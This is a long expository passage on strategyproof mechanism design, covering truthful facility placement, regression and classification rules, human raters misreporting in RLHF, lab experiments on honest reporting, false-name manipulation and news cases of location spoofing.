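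Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, replaced the networks with short, readable programs. A language model writes placement rules in Python, then writes variations on those with a low average distance. A rule whose measured regret exceeds a threshold gets a penalty equal to the length of the road. The programs beat both networks in most of their tests, although their retrained MoulinNet did worse with two facilities than the original had.

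For five uniformly distributed users and four facilities on a 10-kilometre road, the search found a rule with an average distance of 85 metres, half that of the best percentile rule. But 85 metres is the lowest possible average when users' locations are known, so the search had probably rediscovered optimal placement, which users can manipulate. The rule passed because its measured regret was only 7 metres. The test tried ten random lies per user, which can easily miss a useful lie because here one typically has to be within a few hundred metres of the truth.

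Such problems are easier to find when people can read the rule. Given five reports, one program for two facilities always opened them at the first and fourth, which is a truthful rule. Thach and colleagues then worked out what the program does with six users of unequal weight at 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13. It opens the facilities at 1 and 12, and the user at 10 can pull the second one almost to 11 by reporting a point just beyond 11.

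Research on auctions suggests that measured regret is often far too low. In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) re-examined neural networks that sell several items at once. Studies of these networks look for a bidder's best lie by starting from random bids and improving them step by step. When they tested one network with the search settings used for another, its measured regret rose 28-fold. For five bidders and ten items, a thorough search took 217 hours. On a line, a lie is a single number, so a planner can try thousands of lies quickly, but still can't test every possible town.

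*Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) uses no sampling in its final check. Language models developed the search for good lotteries on road networks, and a separate program then tested the results with exact arithmetic. The lotteries mix simple deterministic rules, with odds that change linearly with the reports within each of finitely many regions. This makes average distances quadratic in the locations, so the program can either prove that no lie helps in any town or find a town where one does.

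For three users on a ring road, this gave a truthful lottery whose total distance is at most 1.107 times the lowest possible, compared with 7/6 ≈ 1.167 for Meir's older rule. Rogowski and Dziubiński also proved that no truthful lottery can guarantee less than 1.059. They report that Chan, Lin and Wang have established a ratio of 1.5 for three or more users on a ring, which is better than random dictatorship's 2 − 2/n when there are five or more users.

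### Exact or approximate truthfulness

Chan and colleagues call strategyproofness "a rather stringent and fragile property", because it must hold in every possible town. Relaxing it helps most where exact rules do badly. With four facilities, no known truthful lottery has a ratio that stays bounded as the town grows, while the exponential mechanism comes within metres of the best average distance in a very large town if people are honest. Relaxing strategyproofness gains nothing when the aim is to minimise total distance to one facility on a line. With two or three facilities and five evenly spread users, even a perfect rule could cut the percentile rule's average distance by only 15 to 17 per cent.

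The weak point is the condition that people are honest. A user who could gain only 5 metres by lying probably won't try if the lie takes some effort to work out. An app that calculated each user's best false report would remove that effort, and the planner would then have to predict who uses it and what they report. Users of the app would also gain at the expense of those who truthfully said where they live.

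An exactly truthful rule needs no such predictions, and the planner can advise every user to report her true location. Under an approximately truthful rule, an honest planner would also have to tell users that some of them could get a closer facility by lying.

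## Does the approach carry over when the planner fits a model instead of choosing a place?

Placing one facility on a line is the simplest case of fitting a model to data. The planner collects numbers from users and looks for a single number close to all of them. A planner who fits a line or a curve also looks for numbers close to the reports, but the fitted number can differ between users. The truthfulness of the median carries over to such problems if each user reports only one value.

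### From the median to absolute error

Suppose a warehouse sends five shops the same number of boxes every week, and the shops need 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The error for a shop is the difference between what it gets and what it needs. The sum of the absolute errors is lowest at the median, 4, and the sum of the squared errors at the mean, 4.4. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, note that fitting a constant is equivalent to placing one facility on a line. Minimising absolute error is therefore truthful here, but minimising squared error is not.

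Phantoms have a counterpart too. Adding phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the reports and taking the median is the same as minimising

Σ|y − xᵢ| + |y − 2| + |y − 4| + |y − 6| + |y − 8|.

Machine learning researchers would call the last four terms a regulariser, a penalty that keeps a model near values chosen beforehand. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) shows that each of Moulin's medians minimises absolute error plus such a penalty.

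### One value per user

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the clothing chain Zara, which predicts weekly demand partly from store managers' requests. The team that redesigned the system believed managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item was likely to run short.

In the simplest version of Dekel and colleagues' model, each user has a public feature, such as the size of her shop, and a private value, such as the shop's demand. The planner picks a function from a fixed set, such as all straight lines, and each user wants its prediction for her own shop to be close to her true value. Dekel and colleagues proved that minimising total absolute error is group-strategyproof if the planner fixes a suitable tie-breaking rule in advance and the set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted functions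 is also permitted.

To see why a user can't gain by lying, suppose the fitted curve passes above her true value when she is honest, so she would like to lower it at her shop. The curve has the lowest total error, so no small change that lowers it there reduces the total, even though her own error falls by the full amount of the drop. If she reports a different value below the curve, the error measured from her report falls by the same amount, so the change still doesn't reduce the total. If she reports a value above the curve, that error rises instead, so the change is even worse for the total. Total error is convex, so if no small change reduces it, no large one does either. As with the median, only the side on which her report falls matters.

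Squared error gives distant reports more influence, so users can gain by exaggerating. Dekel and colleagues show that this happens for any convex measure of error whose slope grows without limit, unless the planner has only one function to choose from or can always fit every report exactly. Measures that grow more slowly than distance can also reward false reports. If the planner minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors, it fits the constant 2 to the values 1, 2, 4 and 6. The user with the value 6 can move the constant to 4, closer to their true value, by reporting 4.

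### Several values per user

When a manager reports the demand for several products, she can sometimes gain by lying even if the planner minimizes absolute error. Suppose the planner fits one constant to the values of two managers. The first manager's true values are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The constants 0 and 1 give the same total error, and the planner's tie-breaking rule picks 0, which leaves the first manager with an average error of 2/3. If she reports 1, 1 and 1, the planner picks 1 and her average error falls to 1/3, because the constant is now wrong for one of her products instead of two.

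Dekel and colleagues prevent this with a rule called project-and-fit. The planner first finds the constant that suits each manager best and replaces all her values with it, then fits one constant to everyone's new values. A manager has no reason to exaggerate, because the planner has already changed her values the way she would have.

This rule's total error can be up to three times the lowest possible. Suppose 51 managers each have 51 ones and 50 zeros, and another 50 managers each have 101 zeros. The planner treats the first group as if they had only ones and picks 1, for a total error of 7,600, while picking 0 would give 2,601. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a total error below three times the lowest possible.

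Project-and-fit also works for lines through the origin, but not for straight lines in general. Suppose one user has the value 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 4, and another has 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The planner fits y = x/4, which leaves the second user with an average error of 0.625. If she reports 1 at both of her points, the planner fits y = 1 and her error falls to 0.5. Dekel and colleagues conjectured that with two or more features and at least three values per user, the only truthful rules that can produce every linear function are dictatorships. A dictatorship's ratio has no upper limit here. If the planner can charge users, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would keep reports truthful for any measure of error.

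### A truthful straight line

With one value per user, the planner can also use the resistant line, an older statistical method that is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the planner knows the floor areas of six shops, which range from 100 to 600 square metres, but only the managers know the demand.

| Floor area | True demand | Resistant line | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
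| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9.2 |

The planner separates the three smallest shops from the three largest and looks for the line whose median error is zero in both groups. To find the slope, it draws lines from each small shop to the three large ones and takes the median slope for each small shop. These medians are 1 for the first shop, 2 for the second and 1/3 for the third, and their median is 1. The line with slope 1 and a median error of zero is y = x + 2. It also has the lowest total absolute error for these shops.

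The manager of shop 5 needs 11 but gets a prediction of 7. Under least squares, which minimises squared error, she could raise her prediction to 11 by reporting 21.7. The resistant line does not move if she reports 21.7, because she was already above it. If she reports 5, her prediction falls to 6.2.

The proof works by counting reports, as it does for the median. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a lie changes the line, the new line is entirely above or below the old one in at least one of the groups. Suppose it is above. At least two of the three true values in that group are on or below the old line, and at least two of the three reports are on or above the new one. At least one manager must therefore be in both sets, which means she has lied and her prediction has moved further from her true value. The same argument rules out gains by groups, even in the stricter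 sense.

The guarantee covers only managers who want an accurate prediction. A manager who wants more stock can still get it by exaggerating. For example, the manager of shop 2 can raise her prediction from 4 to 5.7 by reporting 10, although her shop needs only 2. If Zara's managers wanted as much stock as possible, a truthful regression rule wouldn't have stopped them from inflating their requests.

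Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a wider family of such rules in 2004, in which the two groups may overlap or alternate. Chen and colleagues found that users can gain by lying under some of these rules. In one example, the first group is at x = 1, 3 and 5 and the second at x = 0, 2 and 4. The rule fits the line y = 1 to the honest values. The user at x = 4 can raise her prediction from 1 to 1.8 by reporting 1.8 instead of her true value, 3. When the groups alternate, the old and new lines can cross in the middle of both groups, so the counting argument fails. Chen and colleagues proved that separating the groups prevents this. They also extended the resistant line to any number of features, using one more group than there are features.

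Some facts about placement on a line don't carry over to regression. A planner can place a facility at any percentile of the reports without rewarding lies, but quantile regression, the standard way to fit a percentile to data with features, sometimes rewards them. Strategyproof rules in regression can also be open to collusion. With two users, the planner can draw a line that gives each user the other's report as her prediction. Neither can affect her own prediction, but if each reports the other's true value, both predictions become exact.

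### The cost in squared error

Statisticians usually judge a fit by its squared error. For the six shops, the sum of squared errors is 22 for the resistant line and 19.3 for least squares. Chen and colleagues knew only that the best truthful rule's worst-case ratio was between 2 and the number of users. Huang and colleagues proved in 2026 that the best possible ratio for deterministic rules is d + 1, where *d* is the number of coefficients in the model. The ratio is therefore 2 for a constant, which has one coefficient, matching the median's ratio, and 3 for a straight line, which has two, however many users there are.

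Their rule minimises absolute error but gives more weight to some users. A user's leverage hᵢ is the amount by which her own least-squares prediction rises if she adds one unit to her report. It is 0.52 for the smallest and largest shops and 0.18 for the two in the middle. The rule weights each user's error by √hᵢ. Write yᵢ for the true values, ẑᵢ for the rule's predictions, zᵢ* for the least-squares predictions and *Q* for the lowest possible sum of squared errors. The rule's sum is then Q + Σ(ẑᵢ − zᵢ*)², and

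√(Σ(ẑᵢ − zᵢ*)²) ≤ Σ√hᵢ|yᵢ − ẑᵢ| ≤ Σ√hᵢ|yᵢ − zᵢ*| ≤ √(dQ).

For the first step, suppose every value starts on the rule's line, which is then also the least-squares line. Moving value *i* by one unit moves the list of least-squares predictions by √hᵢ, so moving every value to its yᵢ moves the list by at most the weighted sum. The second step holds because the rule minimises that sum, and the third because the leverages add up to *d*. Squaring both ends shows that truthfulness adds at most dQ. Huang and colleagues proposed the weights, and ChatGPT derived the guarantee.

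A lottery can do much better if each user wants a low average absolute error. For a straight line, the planner draws user i with probability hᵢ/2 and fits the line with the lowest squared error among those that pass through her report. If she exaggerates by one unit, the line misses her true value by one unit whenever she is drawn, which adds hᵢ/2 to her average error. Her exaggeration also moves the line in the other draws, but this reduces her average error by at most hᵢ/2, so lying can't lower it overall.

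| Coefficients | Best ratio without a lottery | Best ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |

When the model has one coefficient, the lottery is Feldman and Wilf's coin toss between the mean and a random report. The lottery for a straight line has the same weakness as the coin toss. For the six shops, its average sum of squares is 28.9, compared with 22 for the resistant line. If users want a low average squared error instead, no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below d + 1.

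### Labels instead of numbers

In classification, the planner chooses a rule that gives each item one of two labels. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) describes a building with central heating. Each tenant marks the hours when she wants the heating on, and the landlord must pick one timetable for everybody. A tenant's loss is the number of hours in which the timetable differs from her wishes.

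This is a placement problem on a cube with one dimension for each hour. Every timetable is a corner, and the distance between two corners is the number of hours in which they differ. If the landlord could set each hour separately, a majority vote for each hour would be truthful and minimise the total cost. But the boiler may have to run for at least three hours at a time, which rules out some corners. For some sets of permitted timetables, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the ratio of every deterministic strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to the number of tenants, n. Letting one fixed tenant choose the timetable gives a ratio of at most 2n − 1, so no such rule can do much better in general.

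A random dictator has a ratio of at most 3 − 2/n, whatever timetables the boiler allows. Let dᵢ be tenant *i*'s distance from the best permitted timetable. If the landlord draws tenant *i* and picks the permitted timetable closest to her wishes, it is at most dᵢ away from her. It is therefore at most 2dᵢ from the best timetable and at most dⱼ + 2dᵢ from any other tenant *j*. Averaging the total over all draws gives at most

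(1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dⱼ + 2dᵢ)) = (3 − 2/n) Σᵢ dᵢ.

If each tenant's own wishes form a permitted timetable, the ratio falls to 2 − 2/n, as for ordinary placement. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* proves that no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3 − 2/n for every set of permitted classifiers, because for some sets a truthful rule must pick a dictator at random.

The worst cases can arise with only two timetables. Suppose the landlord can leave the heating on or off for a whole week of 168 hours. Nine tenants want it off all week, and a tenth wants it on for 85 hours. Leaving it off gives a total of 85 wrong hours. A random dictator turns it on one time in ten, so the average total is 236, or 2.8 times as many. With only two options, the landlord can do better by choosing each with probability proportional to the square of the number of tenants who prefer it. The heating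 then goes on one time in 82, and the average total is 103. This lottery's ratio is at most 2, compared with 3 for a majority vote. These are the best possible ratios for truthful rules with and without chance, respectively.

Planners who train a classifier usually see labels for only a sample of the items that users care about, which gives users another reason to lie. A manager who regards most company emails as spam may receive a sample with no spam in it, and she then gains by labeling some of those emails as spam anyway. Meir and colleagues prove that with two classifiers to choose from and large enough samples, the average error rate is at most twice the lowest possible plus a small margin. For ten users and a margin of 10 percentage points, their formula requires about 35,000 labels from each user. Asking each user which of the two classifiers she prefers would be much easier.

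### Changing features to get a better label

"Strategic classification" usually means a different problem, which Hardt and colleagues studied in 2016. In that problem, people change their own features to get a better label from the classifier, rather than misreporting labels to influence what the planner learns. Suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants with a score of at least 60, and raising a score by one point costs an applicant a tenth of what the loan is worth to her. If the bank sets the cut-off at 60, everyone with a score above 50 but below 60 will raise it to 60 and get a loan.

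Chen and colleagues describe the model as a Stackelberg game, in which the bank moves first by announcing its classifier and expects applicants to adapt in response. In this example the bank can set the cut-off at 70, so that reaching it is worthwhile only for applicants who started at 60 or more. The bank then lends to the right people, but those who started between 60 and 70 have to pay to raise scores that were already good enough. Unlike the tenants, who disagree about which timetable is right, the applicants all want the same label, and the bank doesn't try to get truthful reports.

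### Language models tuned on people's ratings

Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to estimate what they value, then trains the model to produce it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters who each care about a different quality. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. A has the higher total benefit, 1 compared with 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the other rater likes it, their ratings cancel out on that quality. The developer then trains the model to give answer B, and the first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one such rater can destroy almost all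 of the group's benefit. Strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by lying, can also lose much of the benefit. With *k* raters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest average benefit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method takes the median of the raters' estimated weights for each quality and, because the estimates are uncertain, chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. They assume that the developer can adjust each quality independently, which is not true of answers A and B. Under that assumption, and with exact estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on each quality. If each rater makes *n* comparisons, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four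 times as many comparisons. With *k* raters, the limit on the lost benefit has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and another that grows in proportion to k/√n. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as raters join. If 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer long answers and 40 per cent strongly dislike them, for example, the method chooses long answers however many raters there are.

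## Do people tell the truth when the rule makes it optimal?

Researchers calculate a strategyproof rule's approximation ratio by assuming that every user is honest. Real users will be honest only if they see that lying can't help them, or believe a planner who tells them so. In laboratory experiments, many people lie even when honesty is their best strategy, but under the median rule most of these lies do little harm.

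### Dividing a budget

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 participants, mostly students, work in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half of the groups used the mean of the five proposals. The others took the median for each project and scaled the three medians to add up to 100.

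Only 6 per cent of proposals were honest under the mean, compared with 19 per cent under the median. A proposal counted as honest only if it matched the participant's ideal exactly. Under the mean, participants soon learned to exaggerate. When they knew only their own ideals, honesty fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. Honesty also declined under the median, where participants had much less reason to lie.

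The scaled median is not quite strategyproof. In one case, the participants' ideals were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first participant instead proposes (35, 35, 30), the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale to exactly her ideal. But nobody in her position found such a lie, so this kind of manipulation doesn't explain the low share of honest proposals.

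A better explanation is that most participants could lie without losing anything. About 60 per cent of proposals under the median rule were best replies to honest proposals from the rest of the group, but most of these best replies were not honest. When participants knew everyone's ideals, those whose proposals could decide the result were honest 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the others. Some participants said afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the others.

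Puppe and Rollmann chose ideals for which the two rules' most natural equilibria coincide, so in theory both rules should have led to the same divisions. But the median rule did better, with an average payoff of 39 points per round compared with 33 under the mean rule.

### Choosing a point on a line

An experiment in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) is closer to placing a facility. In groups of five, 135 students at the University of Cyprus chose a point between 1 and 100, over about 80 rounds. Each student had a true location and lost one point for every unit between that location and the group's choice. Students could see one another's locations and reports, and change their own reports until time ran out.

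Some groups used the mean and some the median. The rest used the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the others, as in figure skating. Users can still pull the facility closer by exaggerating. For users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, honest reports give (1 + 4 + 7)/3 = 4. If the user at 7 reports 10, the planner drops only one of the two reports of 10, and the facility moves to (1 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5. Louis and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium that no group can upset, every user who isn't at the facility reports one end of the road, just as under the mean.

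The table shows how far reports were from true locations on average, and how far the chosen point was from the middle student's location.

| | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport by the middle student | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Misreport by the students next to the middle | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Misreport by the two outermost students | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Distance from the chosen point to the middle student | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

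The outermost students misreported as much under the median as under the mean. They usually lost nothing by doing so, because a report can be far from the truth and still fall on the same side of the median. The middle student, whose report mattered most, was almost truthful. The chosen point was therefore only 2.3 units from the true median on average, and a shift of that size adds at most 2.3 to anyone's distance. The contrast with the other two rules would probably be smaller in ordinary towns, because Louis and colleagues picked locations where the rules should give different results.

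So a planner can get a good site from the median even when the reports are a poor guide to where everyone lives.

In the published version of the study, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) add that dropping extreme reports raises the average payoff but lowers the lowest one. When the facility is placed at the mean of the reports, users' exaggerations bring it closer to the middle of the road, which helps whoever would otherwise be farthest away.

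The median also has equilibria in which everybody lies. If all five users report 9, no single user can move the facility, even though four of them live to its left. In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Cason, Saijo and colleagues tested two strategyproof rules, one with many such equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. Participants chose their best strategy more often under the second. But bad equilibria hardly appeared in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment. When participants knew everyone's ideals, 97 per cent of the results under the median lay between the lowest and highest ideal for every project.

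### Making honesty easier to recognise

People can understand how a rule works without seeing that honesty is best. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, taught people a rule for matching applicants with places, such as pupils with schools. Many learned to calculate its results but still didn't understand that lying couldn't help them. More people understood this when given a "menu" description, which explains that other people's reports determine the options open to a participant, and that her own report is used only to pick her favourite from them. But the description had only a small effect on behaviour on average.

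A planner could describe the median in the same way. For the user at 10, the other reports are 0, 1, 4 and 7, so the facility will go somewhere between 1 and 4. She gets the point in that range closest to the location she reports.

Another approach is to change the procedure. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test than strategyproofness. It compares honesty with a lie at the first point where they require different actions. Honesty is obviously best if its worst possible result from then on is at least as good as the lie's best possible result. A user can then see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do.

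The median fails this test when users submit sealed reports. If the user at 10 reports 10, the facility could still go to 0, because the others may all report 0. If she reports 9, it could go to 10, because the others may all report 10. Lying never helps her, but to see this she has to compare the two reports while holding the others' reports fixed.

Asking users one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are five users, each at either 0 or 10. Whatever the first user answers, the other four can still put the facility at either point, so the first user could get a bad result after telling the truth or a good one after lying. Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2017 that median voting has no obviously strategyproof version.

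Some of Moulin's other rules do have an obviously strategy-proof version. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2020), in *On obvious strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, identified which ones and showed how to run them. If the planner treats three or more users alike, only the rules with all n − 1 phantoms at one point qualify. This is because, for any two neighbouring sites, a single user must be able to settle the choice in favour of one of them, which is impossible if phantoms lie on both sides of the gap.

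With all phantoms at 5, the planner first asks each user which side of 5 she is on. If there are users on both sides, the planner builds at 5. If everyone is on the right, the planner moves a marker slowly right from 5 and builds where the marker is when the first user says stop.

If a user at 7 truthfully says "right", the facility can't end up further from her than 5 is, whereas if she says "left", it can't end up any closer than that. If she stops the moving marker before it reaches her, the facility is fixed there, while waiting can only bring it closer. When the marker reaches 7, stopping it puts the facility at her home. At every step, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying.

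Some evidence suggests that such procedures help when the task is to divide objects among people. In the experiments in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), participants acted truthfully more often under obviously strategyproof versions of two allocation rules than when they submitted complete rankings.

### Reporting under several names

The basic model assumes that each user sends one report. If a planner collects reports online, a user may be able to register several times. Under the median, registering extra names has the same effect as overstating the size of a household whose report counts once per member. If the user at 10 also reports 10 under two false names, the facility moves from 4 to 7. With four false names, it moves to 10, and the total distance for the five real users rises from 16 to 28. Random dictatorship is also vulnerable, because each extra name raises the user's chance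 of being chosen.

Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out which deterministic rules prevent this. If the planner treats all reports alike and never builds where another place would be better for some users and worse for none, the only such rules are again those with all phantoms at one point, and that point must not depend on the number of reports. Under these rules, an extra report matters only if all users are on one side of the point, and then it can only move the facility towards the point and away from every user.

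One can derive the converse from Moulin's theorem. Let β(a, b) be the place where the planner builds when *a* reports are at the left end of the road and *b* at the right end, with at least one at each. A user at the left end must not gain by adding another report there, so β(a + 1, b) can't be to the left of β(a, b). Likewise, β(a, b + 1) can't be to the right of β(a, b). Strategyproofness also means that changing one report from the left end to the right end never moves the facility left. So

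β(a, b) ≤ β(a + 1, b) ≤ β(a, b + 1) ≤ β(a, b),

and all of these places must be the same. They are Moulin's phantoms, so the phantoms are all at one point.

How well these rules perform depends on what the planner wants to minimize. For the maximum distance, they still achieve the best deterministic ratio, 2. For total distance, the ratio is n − 1. Suppose the phantoms and one user are at 5, and the other 99 users are at 10. The facility goes to 5, and the total distance is 99 times the lowest possible. A planner who wants a low total should probably keep the median and make sure each person reports only once.

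Under the median rule, a group can't make all its members better off by lying about their locations, but it can by recruiting outsiders to send extra reports.

### Staying away

If reporting takes no effort, a user never loses by taking part honestly in a median vote, because her report can only move the facility towards her. But filling in a form or attending a meeting takes time, and a user may not bother if her report won't change the result.

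Suppose each user finds taking part as bad as having the facility half a unit farther away, and the planner uses the left of the two middle reports when their number is even. With reports from 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, the facility goes to 4. It stays there if the users at 0, 10, 1 and 7 drop out in that order. The user at 0 then gains by returning, because hers is now the left of the two reports. The user at 4 can no longer affect the result, so she leaves. Nobody has lied, but the facility ends up at 0, where the total distance for all five users is 22 instead of 16.

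Müller and Puppe (2020), in *Strategy-proofness and responsiveness imply minimal participation*, proved that when participation is costly, every strategyproof rule that meets two further mild conditions has a unique equilibrium, in which only one person takes part.

Real people may not calculate so carefully, and some may enjoy voting. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, let students divide money between two campus projects and found no significant difference in participation between the mean and the median, although one might expect more people to take part under the mean because every report moves it.

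### False locations in practice

People do falsify their locations, but in the best-known cases they are competing for something whose location is already fixed. In 2011, a court in Ohio convicted a mother who had used her father's address to send her daughters to school in a neighbouring district. The address determined only who could attend, so everyone outside the district who wanted a place had the same reason to claim an address inside it. This is closer to changing features to get a better label from a classifier than to lying to influence where a facility goes.

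Authorities can check addresses, but the checks can be intrusive. In 2008, officials in Poole, England, secretly watched a family for about three weeks to find out whether it lived in a school's catchment area. The family had told the truth, and a tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

Drivers have a similar reason to lie when an app gives jobs to whoever is nearest. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees close to Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops to get orders before their competitors. In Indonesia, some ride-hailing drivers have used apps that send a false GPS position to appear to be waiting where there are more customers. These drivers misreport a private location, as in the model, but they want to win a job rather than move a facility.

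Navigation apps are closer to facility placement, because they combine many users' reports into a result that affects everyone. In 2016, *The Washington Post* described a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, who reported false accidents on Waze to keep traffic off his street. He was like a user who wants an unwanted facility further away, although he lied about the road rather than his own location.

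In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. The phones' positions were real, but the app treated one pedestrian as many slow drivers. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to reporting under several names, though Weckert did it as an art project and not to get a quieter street.
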